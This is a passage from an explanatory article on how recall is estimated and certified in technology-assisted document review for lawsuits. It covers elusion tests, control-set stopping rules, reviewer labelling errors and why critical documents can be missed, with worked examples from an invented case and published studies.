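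Repeated elusion tests have a similar problem, because each test is another chance to pass by luck. In the version called "accept on zero", a team reviews until it seems to have found nearly everything, then samples the unread documents. If the sample contains any responsive documents, the team uses it to train the software further, resumes the review and tests again later. It stops only when a sample contains none. With 2,000 responsive documents left in the pile of 960,000, a sample of 1,500 would contain none of them about 4.4% of the time. If the review hardly improved between tests, a team that tested ten times would have a 36% chance of getting at least one such sample. Someone who saw only the last test would think the evidence was much stronger than it was.

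Lewis and colleagues also criticise the "countdown" method, in which the team uses an early random sample to estimate how many responsive documents exist and stops when it has found that many. In the invented lawsuit, a sample of 1,500 from the whole collection should contain 15 responsive documents. If it contains ten, the estimate for the whole collection is 6,667, and a team that has found 8,000 has an estimated recall of 120%. If it contains 20, the estimate is 13,333, and the team could read every document without reaching it. The method doesn't allow for an estimate that is too low or too high.

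### Stopping rules with a guarantee

A control set can still provide a valid guarantee if the team decides in advance how many of the set's documents the search must find, and sets that number high enough to allow for luck. Cormack and Grossman proposed a simple version, the target method, in *Engineering Quality and Reliability in Technology-Assisted Review* (2016). Someone draws documents at random until ten are responsive. The team then searches without knowing which ten they are, and continues until it has found them all. Cormack and Grossman proved that this method achieves at least 70% recall at least 95% of the time.

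The guarantee is easy to derive for any number of sampled documents. Call the number r, and suppose that the search stops before it has found a share t of all responsive documents. All r sampled documents must then come within the first share t of the responsive documents in the order of review. Each has a chance of about t of being there, so the chance that all of them are is at most t^r. Finding every one of the r sampled documents therefore supports a claim that recall is at least t, with confidence

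1 − t^r

The formula holds for any search method, provided that the sample doesn't influence the order in which the search finds documents. With ten documents and a recall goal of 70%, the confidence is 97%, higher than Cormack and Grossman claimed. At 95% confidence, ten documents support a recall of 74%, and nine are enough for 70%, as Lewis and colleagues point out. The original proof used the same approximation as the rule of three, which for ten documents puts the missed share at up to 3/10. At 95% confidence, the method needs 14 documents for a recall of 80%, 29 for 90% and 299 for 99%.

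Finding ten responsive documents by random sampling takes about 1,000 draws at a prevalence of 1%, and more as prevalence falls. In the log of one billion conversations with 100 catastrophic ones, someone would have to read about 100 million to find ten of the catastrophic ones. The method can't be used for the five decisive documents in the lawsuit, because it requires ten. Cormack and Grossman acknowledge that the effort can be disproportionate when there are few relevant documents.

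Lewis and colleagues generalise the method to allow the search to miss some of the sampled documents. The team chooses a recall goal t and a control set with r responsive documents. At the moment the review reaches a recall of t, the number of control documents it has found depends on the luck of the draw, and it follows a binomial distribution (the distribution of heads in r tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability t). The team looks for the smallest number j for which the chance of having found fewer than j by that moment is at least 95%:

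Σ C(r, k) t^k (1 − t)^(r − k) ≥ 0.95, summed over k from 0 to j − 1

It then stops when it finds the jth control document. In at least 95% of cases, recall is at least t by then. The target method is the special case in which j equals r. Lewis and colleagues calculated the stopping points below for a recall goal of 80%. The last column adds the average number of random draws needed at 1% prevalence.

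| Responsive documents in the control set | Number to find before stopping | Share | Documents to draw at 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14 | 100% | 1,400 |
| 22 | 21 | 95% | 2,200 |
| 30 | 28 | 93% | 3,000 |
| 50 | 45 | 90% | 5,000 |
| 158 | 135 | 85% | 15,800 |
| 457 | 380 | 83% | 45,700 |

A team whose control set contains 50 responsive documents must find 90% of them to support a claim of 80% recall. The ten-point margin allows for sampling error and shrinks as the control set grows.

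The smallest control set usually doesn't minimize the total reading. A team with only 14 control documents must find every one, and if one is hard to find, the team has to read most of the collection to get to it. Lewis and colleagues simulated reviews of about 160,000 news stories in batches of 200. For one topic, which covered 3% of the stories, the worst of 100 control sets of 14 kept the review going until batch 759 of 805 and required more than 152,000 document readings. A control set of 129 required the least reading in the worst case for that topic. Small increases don't always help. For most topics, 21 control documents were worse than 14, because the team still had to find all of them, and 22 were better, because the team could now miss one. A rule that allows no misses is also very sensitive to labelling mistakes, because the search may never find a wrongly labelled control document.

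### Cheaper rules and newer goals

Drawing a control set is expensive, so researchers have developed many stopping rules that don't need one. *Stopping Methods for Technology Assisted Reviews based on Point Processes* (Stevenson and Bin-Hezam, 2023) describes teams that stop after 50 irrelevant documents in a row. The "knee" method, another of Cormack and Grossman's proposals, stops when responsive documents start turning up much more slowly. Yang and colleagues estimate the number still missing by adding up the probabilities that the software assigns to the unread documents. This estimate is accurate only if the probabilities are, meaning that about 10% of the documents given a probability of 10% are responsive. If the software doesn't recognise some type of responsive document, it will give those documents low probabilities, and the estimate will leave out most of the documents that the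 review missed.

Stevenson and Bin-Hezam's own method fits a curve to the rate at which relevant documents appear in the ranking and extrapolates it to the unread part. On standard test collections, it reached the desired recall without excessive reading in most cases, but its reliability depends on how well the curve fits documents that nobody has read. The target method and the rule from Lewis and colleagues take more reading because they don't rely on the ranking being good. Their guarantees hold for any ranking that the control set didn't influence. Stevenson and Bin-Hezam object that these two methods lead people to read more than necessary by assuming a document is equally likely to be relevant anywhere in the ranking, but neither proof needs that assumption.

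*A Generalised and Adaptable Reinforcement Learning Stopping Method* (Bin-Hezam, 2025) describes a program trained by trial and error to decide when to stop reviewing records. Earlier programs of this kind could be tied to one recall goal, but this one handles several. It compared well with existing methods on six standard datasets, though that doesn't guarantee similar performance on a new collection.

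Other researchers question whether recall is the right goal. *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews* (Fletcher and Stevenson, 2026) examines medical reviews that combine published studies to estimate a diagnostic test's accuracy. Someone deciding whether to use a test may only need to know whether it detects more than 75% of cases. The better of the paper's two stopping rules updates the combined estimate with each relevant study and stops when the 95% interval lies entirely above or below that threshold.

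They tested the rule on 135 questions from published reviews. For questions about the share of cases detected, the rule stopped after finding 41.5% of the relevant studies on average, and its conclusions matched those from all the studies 92.6% of the time. For questions about false alarms, it stopped after finding 31% of the studies, and its conclusions matched 97% of the time. So a search with low recall can still reach the same conclusion as the full evidence. For the share of cases detected, though, one version of the knee method spared reviewers slightly more reading (74.7% of the documents, against 74.1% for the rule) and matched the full evidence more often (98.1% of the time).

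*Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) takes this further by weighing the cost of more reading against its expected value for the decision, and criticises rules that certify recall without regard to cost. Both papers address a real weakness of recall as a goal. But Fletcher and Stevenson's rule works because each new study usually moves a combined average only a little. In a lawsuit, the next document may be the email that reverses the conclusion, and the documents already read may contain no sign that it exists.

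Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari studied whether a better-designed audit could give a guarantee while reading far fewer documents. They proved that labels from the retrieved documents alone, however many there are, can't put any useful limit on what the search missed. The audit has to sample the excluded documents, and they also proved a minimum for how many. Suppose the search excluded N0 documents, and an audit must have a high chance of ruling out m or more missed documents when there are none. It must read on the order of N0/m excluded documents, even if it can choose each one based on those it has already read and also read every retrieved document. An audit that reads far fewer would probably miss all m documents if they were scattered at random, so it couldn't distinguish such a set from one with no missed documents.

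For the three decisive documents in the invented lawsuit, N0/m is 960,000/3, or 320,000. The simple random sample in the previous section needed 606,000 documents for a 95% chance of finding at least one of the three. A cleverer design might reduce that number, but not to a few thousand without assumptions about where the missing documents are.

### Recall across several stages

In many reviews, a company runs search terms over all its email before using the review software, and only the messages that match go into the collection for review. Each stage can lose responsive documents, and later stages can't recover them.

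Suppose the company has five million documents, of which 20,000 are responsive. The search terms select one million documents, including 10,000 of the responsive ones. The software and the reviewers then find 7,000 of those. Recall is 50% for the search terms and 70% for the review that followed, and for the whole process it is

0.5 × 0.7 = 35%

or 7,000 out of 20,000. The multiplication doesn't require the two stages to be independent, because the second figure counts only documents that survived the first. Three stages with a recall of 90% each would find 73%. In Blair and Maron's test, where keyword searches found an average of 20% of the relevant documents, even a perfect second stage could not have raised the total above 20%.

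A control set or elusion sample drawn after the search terms have run covers only the second stage. The company could accurately report 70% recall for that stage even though the whole process missed 65% of the responsive documents. Sampling the four million documents that the search terms rejected would reveal the loss, but only to someone who converts the elusion rate of 0.25% into 10,000 missed documents. A sample of 1,500 would contain about four responsive documents, hardly more than the three in the elusion test that gave an estimated recall of 81%. To certify the whole process, the company must draw its control set from all five million documents. Prevalence there is only 0.4%, so finding 50 responsive documents takes about 12,500 draws instead of 5,000.

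Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari find the same structure in language models that answer questions from a collection of documents. A search step first picks out a few passages for the model. If the search misses the passage with the answer, the model can't get the answer from the documents, however well it handles the passages it receives.

### What a certificate covers

If the reviewers in the invented lawsuit draw a control set with 50 responsive documents and stop when they have found 45 of them, they can state with 95% confidence that they found at least 80% of the responsive documents in the collection. This statement covers only the collection they sampled, not anything that search terms removed earlier, and it counts a document as responsive if the person who read the control set would have called it responsive. The reviewers must also have chosen the stopping rule before they looked at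 the labels. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari make all their guarantees depend on this, because someone who chooses a rule after seeing the results can pick one that happens to give a pass.

With 10,000 responsive documents in the collection, a certified recall of at least 80% means that the reviewers found at least 8,000 and may have missed up to 2,000. The certificate doesn't limit which ones they missed. If they missed 2,000 at random, they would have about a one-in-three chance of finding all five decisive documents, but the certificate doesn't establish that the misses were random. Recall counts every responsive document equally, whether it is the manager's admission or a routine delivery notice that mentions the product. Finding or missing all five decisive documents changes recall by only 0.05 percentage points, so the same certificate can be valid for a review that found all of them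 and for one that found none.

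## Mistakes in judging the records

The calculations so far treat every label as correct. In practice, reviewers reject some responsive documents and accept others that don't meet the request, and the person who reads the validation sample makes mistakes too. The reviewers' mistakes make recall look higher than it is, and an elusion test can't detect them. The sample reader's mistakes can raise or lower the estimate. When responsive documents are rare, even a careful reader can mark more documents responsive by mistake than correctly.

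### Read and rejected

Suppose the reviewers in the invented lawsuit recognise only 6,000 of the 8,000 responsive documents they read. They also mistakenly accept 2,000 of the 32,000 non-responsive documents, so they still report 8,000 responsive documents. The discard pile holds another 2,000 responsive documents, so a perfect elusion test puts recall at 8,000 out of 10,000, or 80%. The review has really found 6,000 out of 10,000, or 60%. The test samples only the discard pile, so it misses the 2,000 responsive documents that the reviewers read and rejected.

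*Navigating Imprecision in Relevance Assessments on the Road to Total Recall* (Cormack and Grossman, 2017) distinguishes system recall from end-to-end recall. System recall is the share of relevant documents that the software put in front of a reader, and end-to-end recall is the share of relevant documents that the reader also judged relevant. In the example, system recall is 80% and end-to-end recall is 60%. An elusion test measures system recall at best, but the other side in a lawsuit receives only the documents that a reader judged relevant.

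In *Generative AI for Complex Document Review*, a June 2026 working paper from the law firm Redgrave LLP, Robert Keeling and three co-authors measured both on real documents. According to Cameron's *Gen AI TAR*, they ran two reviews of the same 45,004 documents from a public archive on the opioid maker Mallinckrodt. A document was responsive only if it showed that someone had complied with, broken or recklessly disregarded US rules on drug marketing and controlled substances. One review used a generative AI tool, Relativity aiR for Review. The other was a technology-assisted review with Relativity's active learning software and 24 reviewers. An expert then read a random sample of 1,000 documents from the whole collection, without seeing the AI tool's results, and marked 73 as responsive. Keeling's *Results Are In* compares the two reviews with the expert's labels.

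| | Generative AI tool | Active learning and 24 reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 88% | 64% |
| Precision | 29% | 39% |
| Responsive share of the documents treated as not responsive | 1% | 3% |
| Human time | 18 hours | 1,123 hours |

The active learning software had also run its own elusion test. It found no responsive documents in a sample from its discard pile, so it reported a recall of 100%. In a passage that ACEDS quotes, the working paper explains that the 100% describes only the documents that the software set aside, while the 64% covers every document, including those that reviewers had read and wrongly rejected. The software also trains on these wrong rejections and learns to rank similar documents lower.

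With 73 responsive documents in the sample, a recall of 64% means the team found 47 of them. With so few documents, the 95% interval is wide, from roughly 52% to 75%, but even the top of that range is far below 100%. The paper's explanation assumes that whoever read the elusion sample judged it correctly. If members of the same team read it, they may have rejected responsive documents there too, in which case the software caused some of the loss.

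Keeling, a co-managing partner of Redgrave who works as discovery counsel, published his summary on Relativity's blog. Relativity sells both tools and advertises the study in *Putting Gen AI to the Test*, promising a 98% reduction in review hours. It has an obvious interest in the newer tool winning, though less in publicising how far off its own software's 100% was. The reviewers had no such stake, and Cimplifi, which supplied them, says in *Supporting a Data Driven Look at AI Accuracy in Document Review* (2026) that they didn't know they were part of a study.

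### The same sample, read by someone else

O'Halloran, McManus and colleagues (2024) made a larger comparison in *Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology-Assisted Review*, using 169,000 of the more than 300 million documents in a roughly $1 billion Irish lawsuit over the collapse of an insurance company. They grouped the defendant's requests into ten topics, which ten barristers, working in pairs, reviewed with two competing programs. The barristers were to stop once fewer than 5% of the documents were relevant in three consecutive batches of 200.

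To estimate recall, the researchers divided the documents into eleven groups according to which program had shown them to a barrister and how the barristers had labelled them. They sampled up to 400 documents from each of ten groups and 1,600 from the group that neither program had shown to a barrister. An independent reader judged the samples without knowing the earlier labels. For the commercial program, the researchers also ran the elusion test that its maker recommends. The original barristers read the elusion sample first, and then an independent reader also read it. The lawsuit settled before the researchers could finish every check, but they obtained all three recall estimates for six topics.

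| Topic | Blind sample from all groups | Elusion test, original barristers | Same elusion sample, independent reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 94% | 94% |
| 3 | 69% | 89% | 98% |
| 4 | 54% | 40% | 54% |
| 5 | 24% | 40% | 32% |
| 7 | 42% | 67% | 93% |
| 9 | 55% | 91% | 40% |

The barristers' elusion tests gave higher recall than the blind sample in five topics, by 16 to 36 percentage points, and lower recall in topic 4. O'Halloran and colleagues call for lawyers to stop using the test. The difference between the last two columns is at least as worrying, because both come from the same documents. For topic 9, recall fell from 91% to 40% when the reader changed, a difference that no confidence interval for the sample would have covered.

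The reader's motives may contribute. Harbison, Grossman and colleagues describe the same lawsuit in *Factors Affecting the Performance of Reviewers in a Large-Scale Technology-Assisted Review Project*. They argue that people reading an elusion sample have an incentive to mark as few documents relevant as possible, since each one lowers the recall of their own review. These readers may apply a stricter standard than before without noticing. This incentive doesn't explain topics 3 and 7, where the independent reader's estimate was higher still.

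Two of the researchers, Maura Grossman and Gordon Cormack, developed the competing program, so they had an interest in it winning and in discrediting the test that its commercial rival recommends. The Redgrave result is useful partly because it supports the same conclusion and came from people with different interests.

### What courts have ordered

The remedy is to sample the documents that people have read as well as those they haven't. In the Broiler Chicken antitrust litigation in Illinois in 2018, Grossman, as special master (an expert appointed by the court), wrote an order requiring a sample of 500 documents that reviewers had marked as responsive, 500 that they had rejected and 2,000 that nobody had read. Someone judges all 3,000 afresh, and the results from each group are scaled up to that group's full size.

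Douglas Forrest, in the ACEDS article, shows how much this can change with an invented review of five million documents.

| | Marked responsive | Rejected | Unread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 250,000 | 750,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Sample | 500 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Responsive on second reading | 450 | 200 | 40 |
| Estimated responsive documents | 225,000 | 300,000 | 80,000 |

An elusion test alone would give a recall of 250,000 out of 330,000, or 76%. The three-part sample gives 225,000 out of 605,000, or 37%. (Forrest's table gives the total as 530,000, but his recall calculation uses the correct sum.) Sampling error can't account for the difference, because the 95% interval is about 71% to 82% for the elusion estimate and 34% to 40% for the three-part estimate. Forrest chose the numbers to make his point, and a team that wrongly rejects 300,000 documents would be unusually bad.

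Companies that must produce documents often prefer an elusion test because it is cheaper. ACEDS's *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size* adds that the results are easier to interpret and that nearly all the reviewed documents remain available to train the software. These arguments are good against a large control set but weak against the three-part sample, which adds only 1,000 documents. O'Halloran and colleagues put an average reviewer's speed at about 300 documents a day, so the extra work would take one person less than four days, after a review in which people had already read a million documents.

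Producing parties also argue that they know their own records best and should be free to choose any reasonable method. In the Insulin Pricing litigation in New Jersey, Magistrate Judge Singh accepted that principle in April 2025 and was reluctant to impose one side's validation methods on the other. But the defendant still had to show that its method was reasonable, and it hadn't done so on the limited record. The judge was concerned that its elusion-based proposal would produce "opaque and potentially unreliable recall calculations" and ordered the Broiler Chicken process. A company with better evidence could still justify an elusion test in another case.

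The court handling passenger sexual assault claims against Uber in California also rejected a proposal to use elusion alone and required the three-part sample with the same sizes. That order is filed under MDL No. 3084, but Forrest's footnote gives the docket number of the Insulin case. Forrest works for an e-discovery services company and has advised the plaintiffs' lawyers in both cases, so he is reporting rulings that favored his own side. Grossman took part in both the Broiler Chicken order and the Irish study, so the legal precedent and the research behind it are less independent than they look.

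Sampling from the whole collection doesn't help catch labelling mistakes if nobody rereads the labelled documents. Relativity's *Project Validation and Elusion Testing* describes an option that samples from the entire project but doesn't show reviewers any document that already has a label.

### How much readers disagree

The three-part sample treats the second reading as the truth, but second readers make mistakes too. In the Irish case, Harbison and colleagues gave paired barristers some of the same documents and compared their labels. Agreement ranged from 56% to 97% across twelve reviews and was below 80% in four. The barristers were experienced, had the same briefing and earned commercial rates. Their disagreements were often over fundamentals, not just borderline documents.

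Even these percentages can make the readers look more reliable than they are. If two people each mark a random 98% of the documents as relevant, they will agree on about 96% of them.

Some barristers also drifted from their instructions. In one review by four people, three were marking 15% or less of their documents as relevant by their last batches. The fourth was still marking 97% as relevant at batch 39 and carried on to batch 52. Harbison and colleagues found that reviewers sometimes formed their own idea of relevance from documents they had already seen, although their briefing notes gave the correct definition. A stopping rule that depends on falling yields won't work properly with such a reviewer.

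People don't always agree with themselves either. Cormack and Grossman studied a state archivist, Roger Christman, who had classified 401,960 emails from Tim Kaine's time as governor of Virginia. He later judged 2,798 of them again without seeing his earlier labels, and changed his answer on 901. That is nearly a third, but the researchers hadn't drawn the sample evenly from the whole collection, so this fraction isn't his rate of inconsistency for all the emails.

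Disagreement does much less harm when the aim is to compare two search methods. Grossman, Cormack and Roegiest (2017), in *Automatic and Semi-Automatic Document Selection for Technology-Assisted Review*, compared official relevance labels with a set that one competing team had "corrected". On average, 75% of the documents labeled relevant in either set were labeled relevant in both. When the researchers retrained and rescored their own program with the corrected labels, its recall stayed at 79%. They found no evidence that disagreement between assessors had altered the official ranking of the competitors. Errors that affect all methods about equally largely cancel out in a comparison, but not in a claim that one review found at least 80% of the responsive documents.

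### When false alarms outnumber true finds

Suppose a reader judges a random sample from a pile in which a share p of the documents is responsive. The reader's sensitivity, Se, is the share of responsive documents marked as such, and the specificity, Sp, is the share of other documents correctly left unmarked. The share the reader can be expected to mark, called the apparent rate, is

p × Se + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp)

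If the true rate in a pile is 0.2%, a sample of 1,500 contains three responsive documents on average. A reader with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99% would, on average, recognise 2.4 of them and wrongly mark 15 others, giving an apparent rate of 1.16%, almost six times the true one. In the invented lawsuit, this would raise the estimated number of missed documents from 1,920 to about 11,100 and lower the estimated recall from 81% to 42%. An adequate review would then look like a failure, even though the reader judged nearly all the documents correctly. Something similar may have happened in topic 4 of the Irish study, where the independent reader's estimate from the same elusion sample was higher than the barristers'.

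If the reader's error rates are known, the calculation can be reversed. Epidemiologists call this the Rogan-Gladen correction, after the two researchers who published it in 1978 for medical screening tests:

p = (apparent rate + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

With the figures above, the corrected rate is (0.0116 − 0.01)/0.79, or 0.2%, which is the true rate. But the result depends heavily on the assumed specificity. If the analyst assumes a specificity of 98.8%, the corrected rate is −0.05%, which is impossible. At 99.2%, it is 0.45%, more than twice the true value. Sensitivity matters far less. Assuming 70% when the true sensitivity is 80% changes the corrected rate only from 0.20% to 0.23%.

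Measuring a specificity of 99% to within 0.2 percentage points requires testing the reader on about 9,500 non-responsive documents whose correct labels are known, more than six times the size of the elusion sample. Even then, sampling error in the elusion sample of 1,500 would leave a margin of about 0.7 percentage points either side of the corrected 0.2%, so at this prevalence the correction is useful mainly as a warning.

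False alarms do the most damage where each sampled document stands for many others. The research exercise described in *Overview of the TREC 2010 Legal Track* (Cormack, Grossman and colleagues) used a collection of 685,592 documents. On average, about 604,000 of these were in the group that the competing systems had ranked lowest, and assessors read only 553 of that group for each topic, so each label stood for about 1,090 documents. One topic had an estimated total of 866 relevant documents, and a single false alarm in the lowest group would have more than doubled that estimate. The organisers had three people judge every sampled document and used the majority view. In a separate part of the exercise, they gave 10% of the documents to more than one reviewer and used the disagreements to estimate and correct for errors.

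In the Redgrave study, the expert had marked 927 of the 1,000 sampled documents as not responsive. The AI tool, a language model, wrongly flagged about one in six of these, and the human team about one in thirteen. At those rates, a sample of 1,500 with three responsive documents would produce around 250 false alarms from the tool and almost 120 from the team. The opioid documents were deliberately difficult, and an ordinary discard pile should contain fewer that look responsive but aren't. Still, the tool isn't accurate enough to estimate a rate of 0.2% on its own, despite its 88% recall. It could reduce the work by selecting about 250 documents for a person to read, but that person would miss any responsive documents it failed to flag.

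The problem gets worse as prevalence falls. A random sample of one million conversations from the invented log of one billion contains 0.1 catastrophic ones on average. A grader (a language model instructed to judge whether a conversation shows a given behaviour) would wrongly mark about 1,000 conversations in that sample as catastrophic, even if it made a mistake only once in 1,000.

### What a second reading repairs

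Removing false alarms takes little work because a second reader only has to check the documents the first one marked. The table uses the same reader as before, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99%, and assumes that any further readers are equally good and make mistakes independently.

| How the sample of 1,500 is read | Responsive documents recognised | Apparent rate (true rate 0.2%) | Average number of readings |
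|---|---|---|---|
| One reader | 80% | 1.16% | 1,500 |
| A second reader checks the marked documents, and both must agree | 64% | 0.14% | 1,517 |
| Two readers judge everything, and either can mark a document | 96% | 2.18% | 3,000 |
| A third reader settles disagreements between two | 90% | 0.21% | 3,031 |

Seventeen extra readings remove almost all the false alarms. They also make the Rogan-Gladen correction much more stable. With the two readers' combined error rates, the corrected estimate stays between 0.19% and 0.21% whether each reader's specificity is assumed to be 98.8% or 99.2%. But the two readers together miss more responsive documents, and finding those requires another reading of all the unmarked documents. Cormack and Grossman suggest choosing the rule to suit the purpose, so if recall matters most, a document should count as relevant when either reader marks it so.

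They also tested a way to find wrong labels with less work, by rereading only the documents where the reviewer's label conflicts with the software's ranking. This is likely to catch a reviewer who carelessly rejects one responsive document among many similar ones. But if the whole team has misunderstood what makes a document responsive, the software will have learned the same misunderstanding, and its rankings will rarely conflict with the team's labels.

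The table also relies on a weak assumption, that readers make mistakes independently. They tend to make mistakes on the same ambiguous documents, so second readings correct fewer errors in practice than these figures suggest. Blinding removes one cause of shared error, the temptation to follow an earlier label or to expect nothing relevant in the discard pile. It doesn't clarify an ambiguous request or supply background knowledge that a reader lacks.

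The archivist's 901 contradictory labels went back to him for a third judgement, again blind. In the Redgrave study, by contrast, the expert saw the AI tool's reasons and citations when he reconsidered 151 documents that he had marked as not responsive and the tool had flagged. He changed ten to responsive and, according to Cameron, moved six more to "borderline". If the ten changes are right, the expert, whose labels were the standard for measuring everyone else, had originally missed at least ten of 83 responsive documents, or 12%. On his revised labels, the AI tool's recall would be 89% and the human team's between 57% and 69%, depending on how many of the ten the team had found.

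Keeling presents the changes as evidence that the tool helps experts. Cameron objects that nobody checked whether the tool's reasons were correct or just persuasive, and that the expert never saw arguments against the documents he had marked as responsive. Cameron is right that this second look could only add responsive documents that the tool had already flagged. He proposes testing changes in both directions and having another independent expert judge the result.

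The reader's sensitivity also limits what any amount of sampling can achieve for critical items. If reviewers recognise every decisive document they read, as the earlier calculation assumed, they must read about 606,000 of the 960,000 documents in the discard pile for a 95% chance of finding at least one of the three decisive ones. If they recognise each one only 80% of the time, they must read about 758,000. At 60%, even reading the entire pile gives them only a 94% chance. An email in private code words could well be that hard to recognise, and a second reading won't help if its meaning depends on facts that none of the readers know.

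## Why the missed documents can be the decisive ones

Even when readers make no mistakes, a review that finds 80% of the responsive documents can miss the ones that matter most through bad luck alone. Suppose the review in the invented lawsuit misses documents at random, so each of the five decisive documents has an 80% chance of being found, independently of the others. The chance of finding all five is 0.8^5, or about 33%. On average the review misses one of them, and about 6% of the time it misses three or more. The review in the example missed three, which is unlucky but doesn't prove that anything was wrong with the software.

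| Recall for responsive documents | Chance of finding all five decisive documents | Chance of losing three or more |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 17% | 16% |
| 80% | 33% | 6% |
| 90% | 59% | 0.9% |
| 95% | 77% | 0.1% |
| 99% | 95% | 0.001% |

A lawyer who wants a 95% chance of having all five therefore needs 99% recall. If 1% of the documents are relevant, certifying that recall with the target method takes about 29,900 random draws.

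The table assumes that the review misses each decisive document independently of the others. If all five belong to one email exchange, software that finds one will probably find the rest. In the extreme case, it finds either all five or none, with an 80% chance of finding them all. The average number missed is still one, but the chance of missing all five rises from 0.03% to 20%.

### Misses that follow a pattern

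Reviews have no particular reason to miss documents at random, and a good overall recall says little about any one subtopic. If a subtopic makes up a share f of the responsive documents and overall recall is R, the review must have found at least this share of the subtopic:

1 − (1 − R)/f

Overall recall of 80% guarantees 60% recall for a subtopic that makes up half of the responsive documents, and 20% for one that makes up a quarter. It guarantees nothing for a subtopic that makes up a fifth or less. The review in the invented lawsuit could miss all 2,000 documents about a supplier's warnings and still have 80% recall if it found every other responsive document.

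An elusion sample of 1,500 might expose a gap that large, because it would contain about three of the missing documents, all mentioning the supplier. If the missing subtopic had only 100 documents, the sample would have an 86% chance of containing none of them.

Such gaps can arise from the way the software learns. If the labelled examples include nothing about the supplier, and the supplier's letters use different vocabulary, the letters get low scores. Nobody reads them, so the model never receives the labels that would correct it. To speed up learning, some programs select the documents about which the model is least certain for reviewers to label. This can make the problem worse, because the model may give confident but wrong scores to a group of documents unlike any it has seen, and the program then never selects them for review. Researchers call this the missed cluster effect.

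Some documents are also hard to recognise on their own. A scanned page or photograph is searchable only if text-recognition software can read it. An attachment may make sense only next to its covering email. Grossman and Cormack reject the common belief that technology-assisted review can't handle short documents or spreadsheets. They trace the belief to a weaker method, nearest neighbour, which gives each document the label of the most similar training example. They may well be right about most short documents, but a reply that reads "fine, go ahead" contains no words about the defect that a model could use.

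Drafts can lack the features that a search relies on. In Oracle's lawsuit over Google's use of Java in its Android phone software, one of the most contested documents was an email that a Google engineer, Tim Lindholm, wrote in August 2010. He said that the company's founders had asked him to look into alternatives to Java, that the alternatives were poor, and that Google needed to negotiate a licence. He addressed the email to a Google lawyer, among others, and labelled it as work for an attorney, so Google withheld the finished version as privileged (legally confidential). But his computer had saved several drafts before he added the lawyer's name and the label. Google's screening software didn't flag them, and Google handed them to Oracle. The courts refused to let Google take them back.

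That mistake was the opposite of the ones in a discard pile, because the software released a document it should have held back, and no one had used a sample to certify the screening. The email also didn't settle the case, which Google won in the Supreme Court in 2021. But it shows that a decisive document can be an unfinished message with a few damaging sentences and none of the usual labels.

### Why culpable authors are harder to find

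Misses are most worrying when important documents are more likely to be missed than others. Blair and Maron found such a pattern in their 1985 test. The lawyers wanted everything about a particular accident, so the paralegals searched for "accident" together with the relevant names. The researchers later found documents that called it an "event", a "situation" or a "difficulty", often without any of the names. People who wrote critically about it tended to say "accident", while those who were personally involved, and perhaps to blame, preferred phrases such as "unfortunate situation". One set of minutes opened with a speaker remarking that everyone knew why they were there. Other documents discussed only the technical cause, or dated from before the accident and so couldn't mention it.

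Euphemism matters more than ordinary variety in language, because the people whose admissions a lawyer is looking for had the most reason to avoid plain words. Blair and Maron didn't measure how often euphemism hid a vital document, so the size of the effect is unknown.

Searches also missed documents because of innocent differences in wording. When the researchers looked for documents about "trap correction", they found others that called it "wire warp", and then others that called it the "shunt correction system". The inventor's own papers used the name "Roman circle method", and documents about tests in another city called it the "air truck". The researchers ran out of time after more than 40 hours of searching, and they had no reason to think they had found every name. For another request, the paralegals had used three key terms, and the researchers found 26 more words and phrases that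 retrieved additional relevant documents. Misspellings such as "guage" hid documents too.

Trained software handles some of this better than the 1985 searches did. Those searches often required several words to appear together, which made them more likely to miss relevant documents. In Blair and Maron's illustration, the searcher thinks of one word with a probability of 0.6, and a relevant document contains it with a probability of 0.7. For a second word, the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.6. A search that requires both words finds a given relevant document with a probability of 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6, or about 13%. A model that adds up evidence from many words can still find a document when one of them is absent. It could also learn that "wire warp" belongs to the subject, but only after a reviewer has labelled a document that uses the phrase.

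Of the 40 scored requests, only one exceeded the 75% recall that the lawyers believed they had reached, and 29 were below the average of 20%. The paralegals weren't obviously to blame. When a lawyer repeated five of the searches himself, his average recall was 15%, compared with 11% for the paralegals, a difference that could easily be chance. Blair (1996), in *STAIRS Redux*, attributes the lawyers' confidence to what the information scientist Don Swanson called the "fallacy of abundance". They found so many useful documents so easily that they assumed few were left.

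Grossman and Cormack cite later tests of keyword searching for lawsuits as consistent with the 1985 result. Average recall in those tests was 22% in 2007 and 24% in 2008. In 2006 it was 57%, so keyword searches don't always miss so much.

None of this counts against sampling as a check, because the researchers drew their samples only after the lawyers had stopped searching. Blair explains that they chose where to sample by altering the lawyers' searches. If a search required four terms, they sampled documents that contained some but not all of the four, which gave 14 separate groups. Both the search and the samples would have missed a decisive document that contained none of the four terms.

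The test also provides no evidence that the missed documents changed the outcome. Blair identifies the case as a $237 million lawsuit between San Francisco and the contractors that built the region's BART rail system. The case settled just before the study, partly because the defence had convinced the city that it had better control of its documents.

### Recall across subtopics

Tests with labelled subtopics should show whether software tends to overlook whole subtopics. Cormack and Grossman (2015), in *Multi-Faceted Recall of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review*, ran such tests on simulated reviews that used continuous active learning, in which the model retrains as reviewers label more of the top-ranked documents. The reviews achieved high recall for each subtopic as well as for the topic as a whole. They concluded that the results should ease the concern that a review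 could reach high overall recall while excluding identifiable categories of relevant information.

A plausible reason is that once reviewers have read most of the documents on the dominant subtopic, the best-scoring documents left come from other subtopics. Correctly labeling one document from a neglected subtopic can then raise the scores of similar ones. This has fewer chances to happen in a review that stops training early.

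The finding is good evidence that reviews don't routinely miss whole categories of documents. Grossman and Cormack have a stake in the method, since they own the trademark on its name, but their argument is sound and they tested the right thing. The finding is less reassuring about the five decisive documents, because each may be the only one of its kind. In that case, finding four would not help the model find the fifth. Even 95% recall within a subtopic of 100 documents leaves five missing, any of which could be decisive.

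### Evidence that important documents are easier to find

Important documents might also be easier to find than ordinary ones. They often discuss the subject at length, resemble the examples that reviewers start with, and attract replies.

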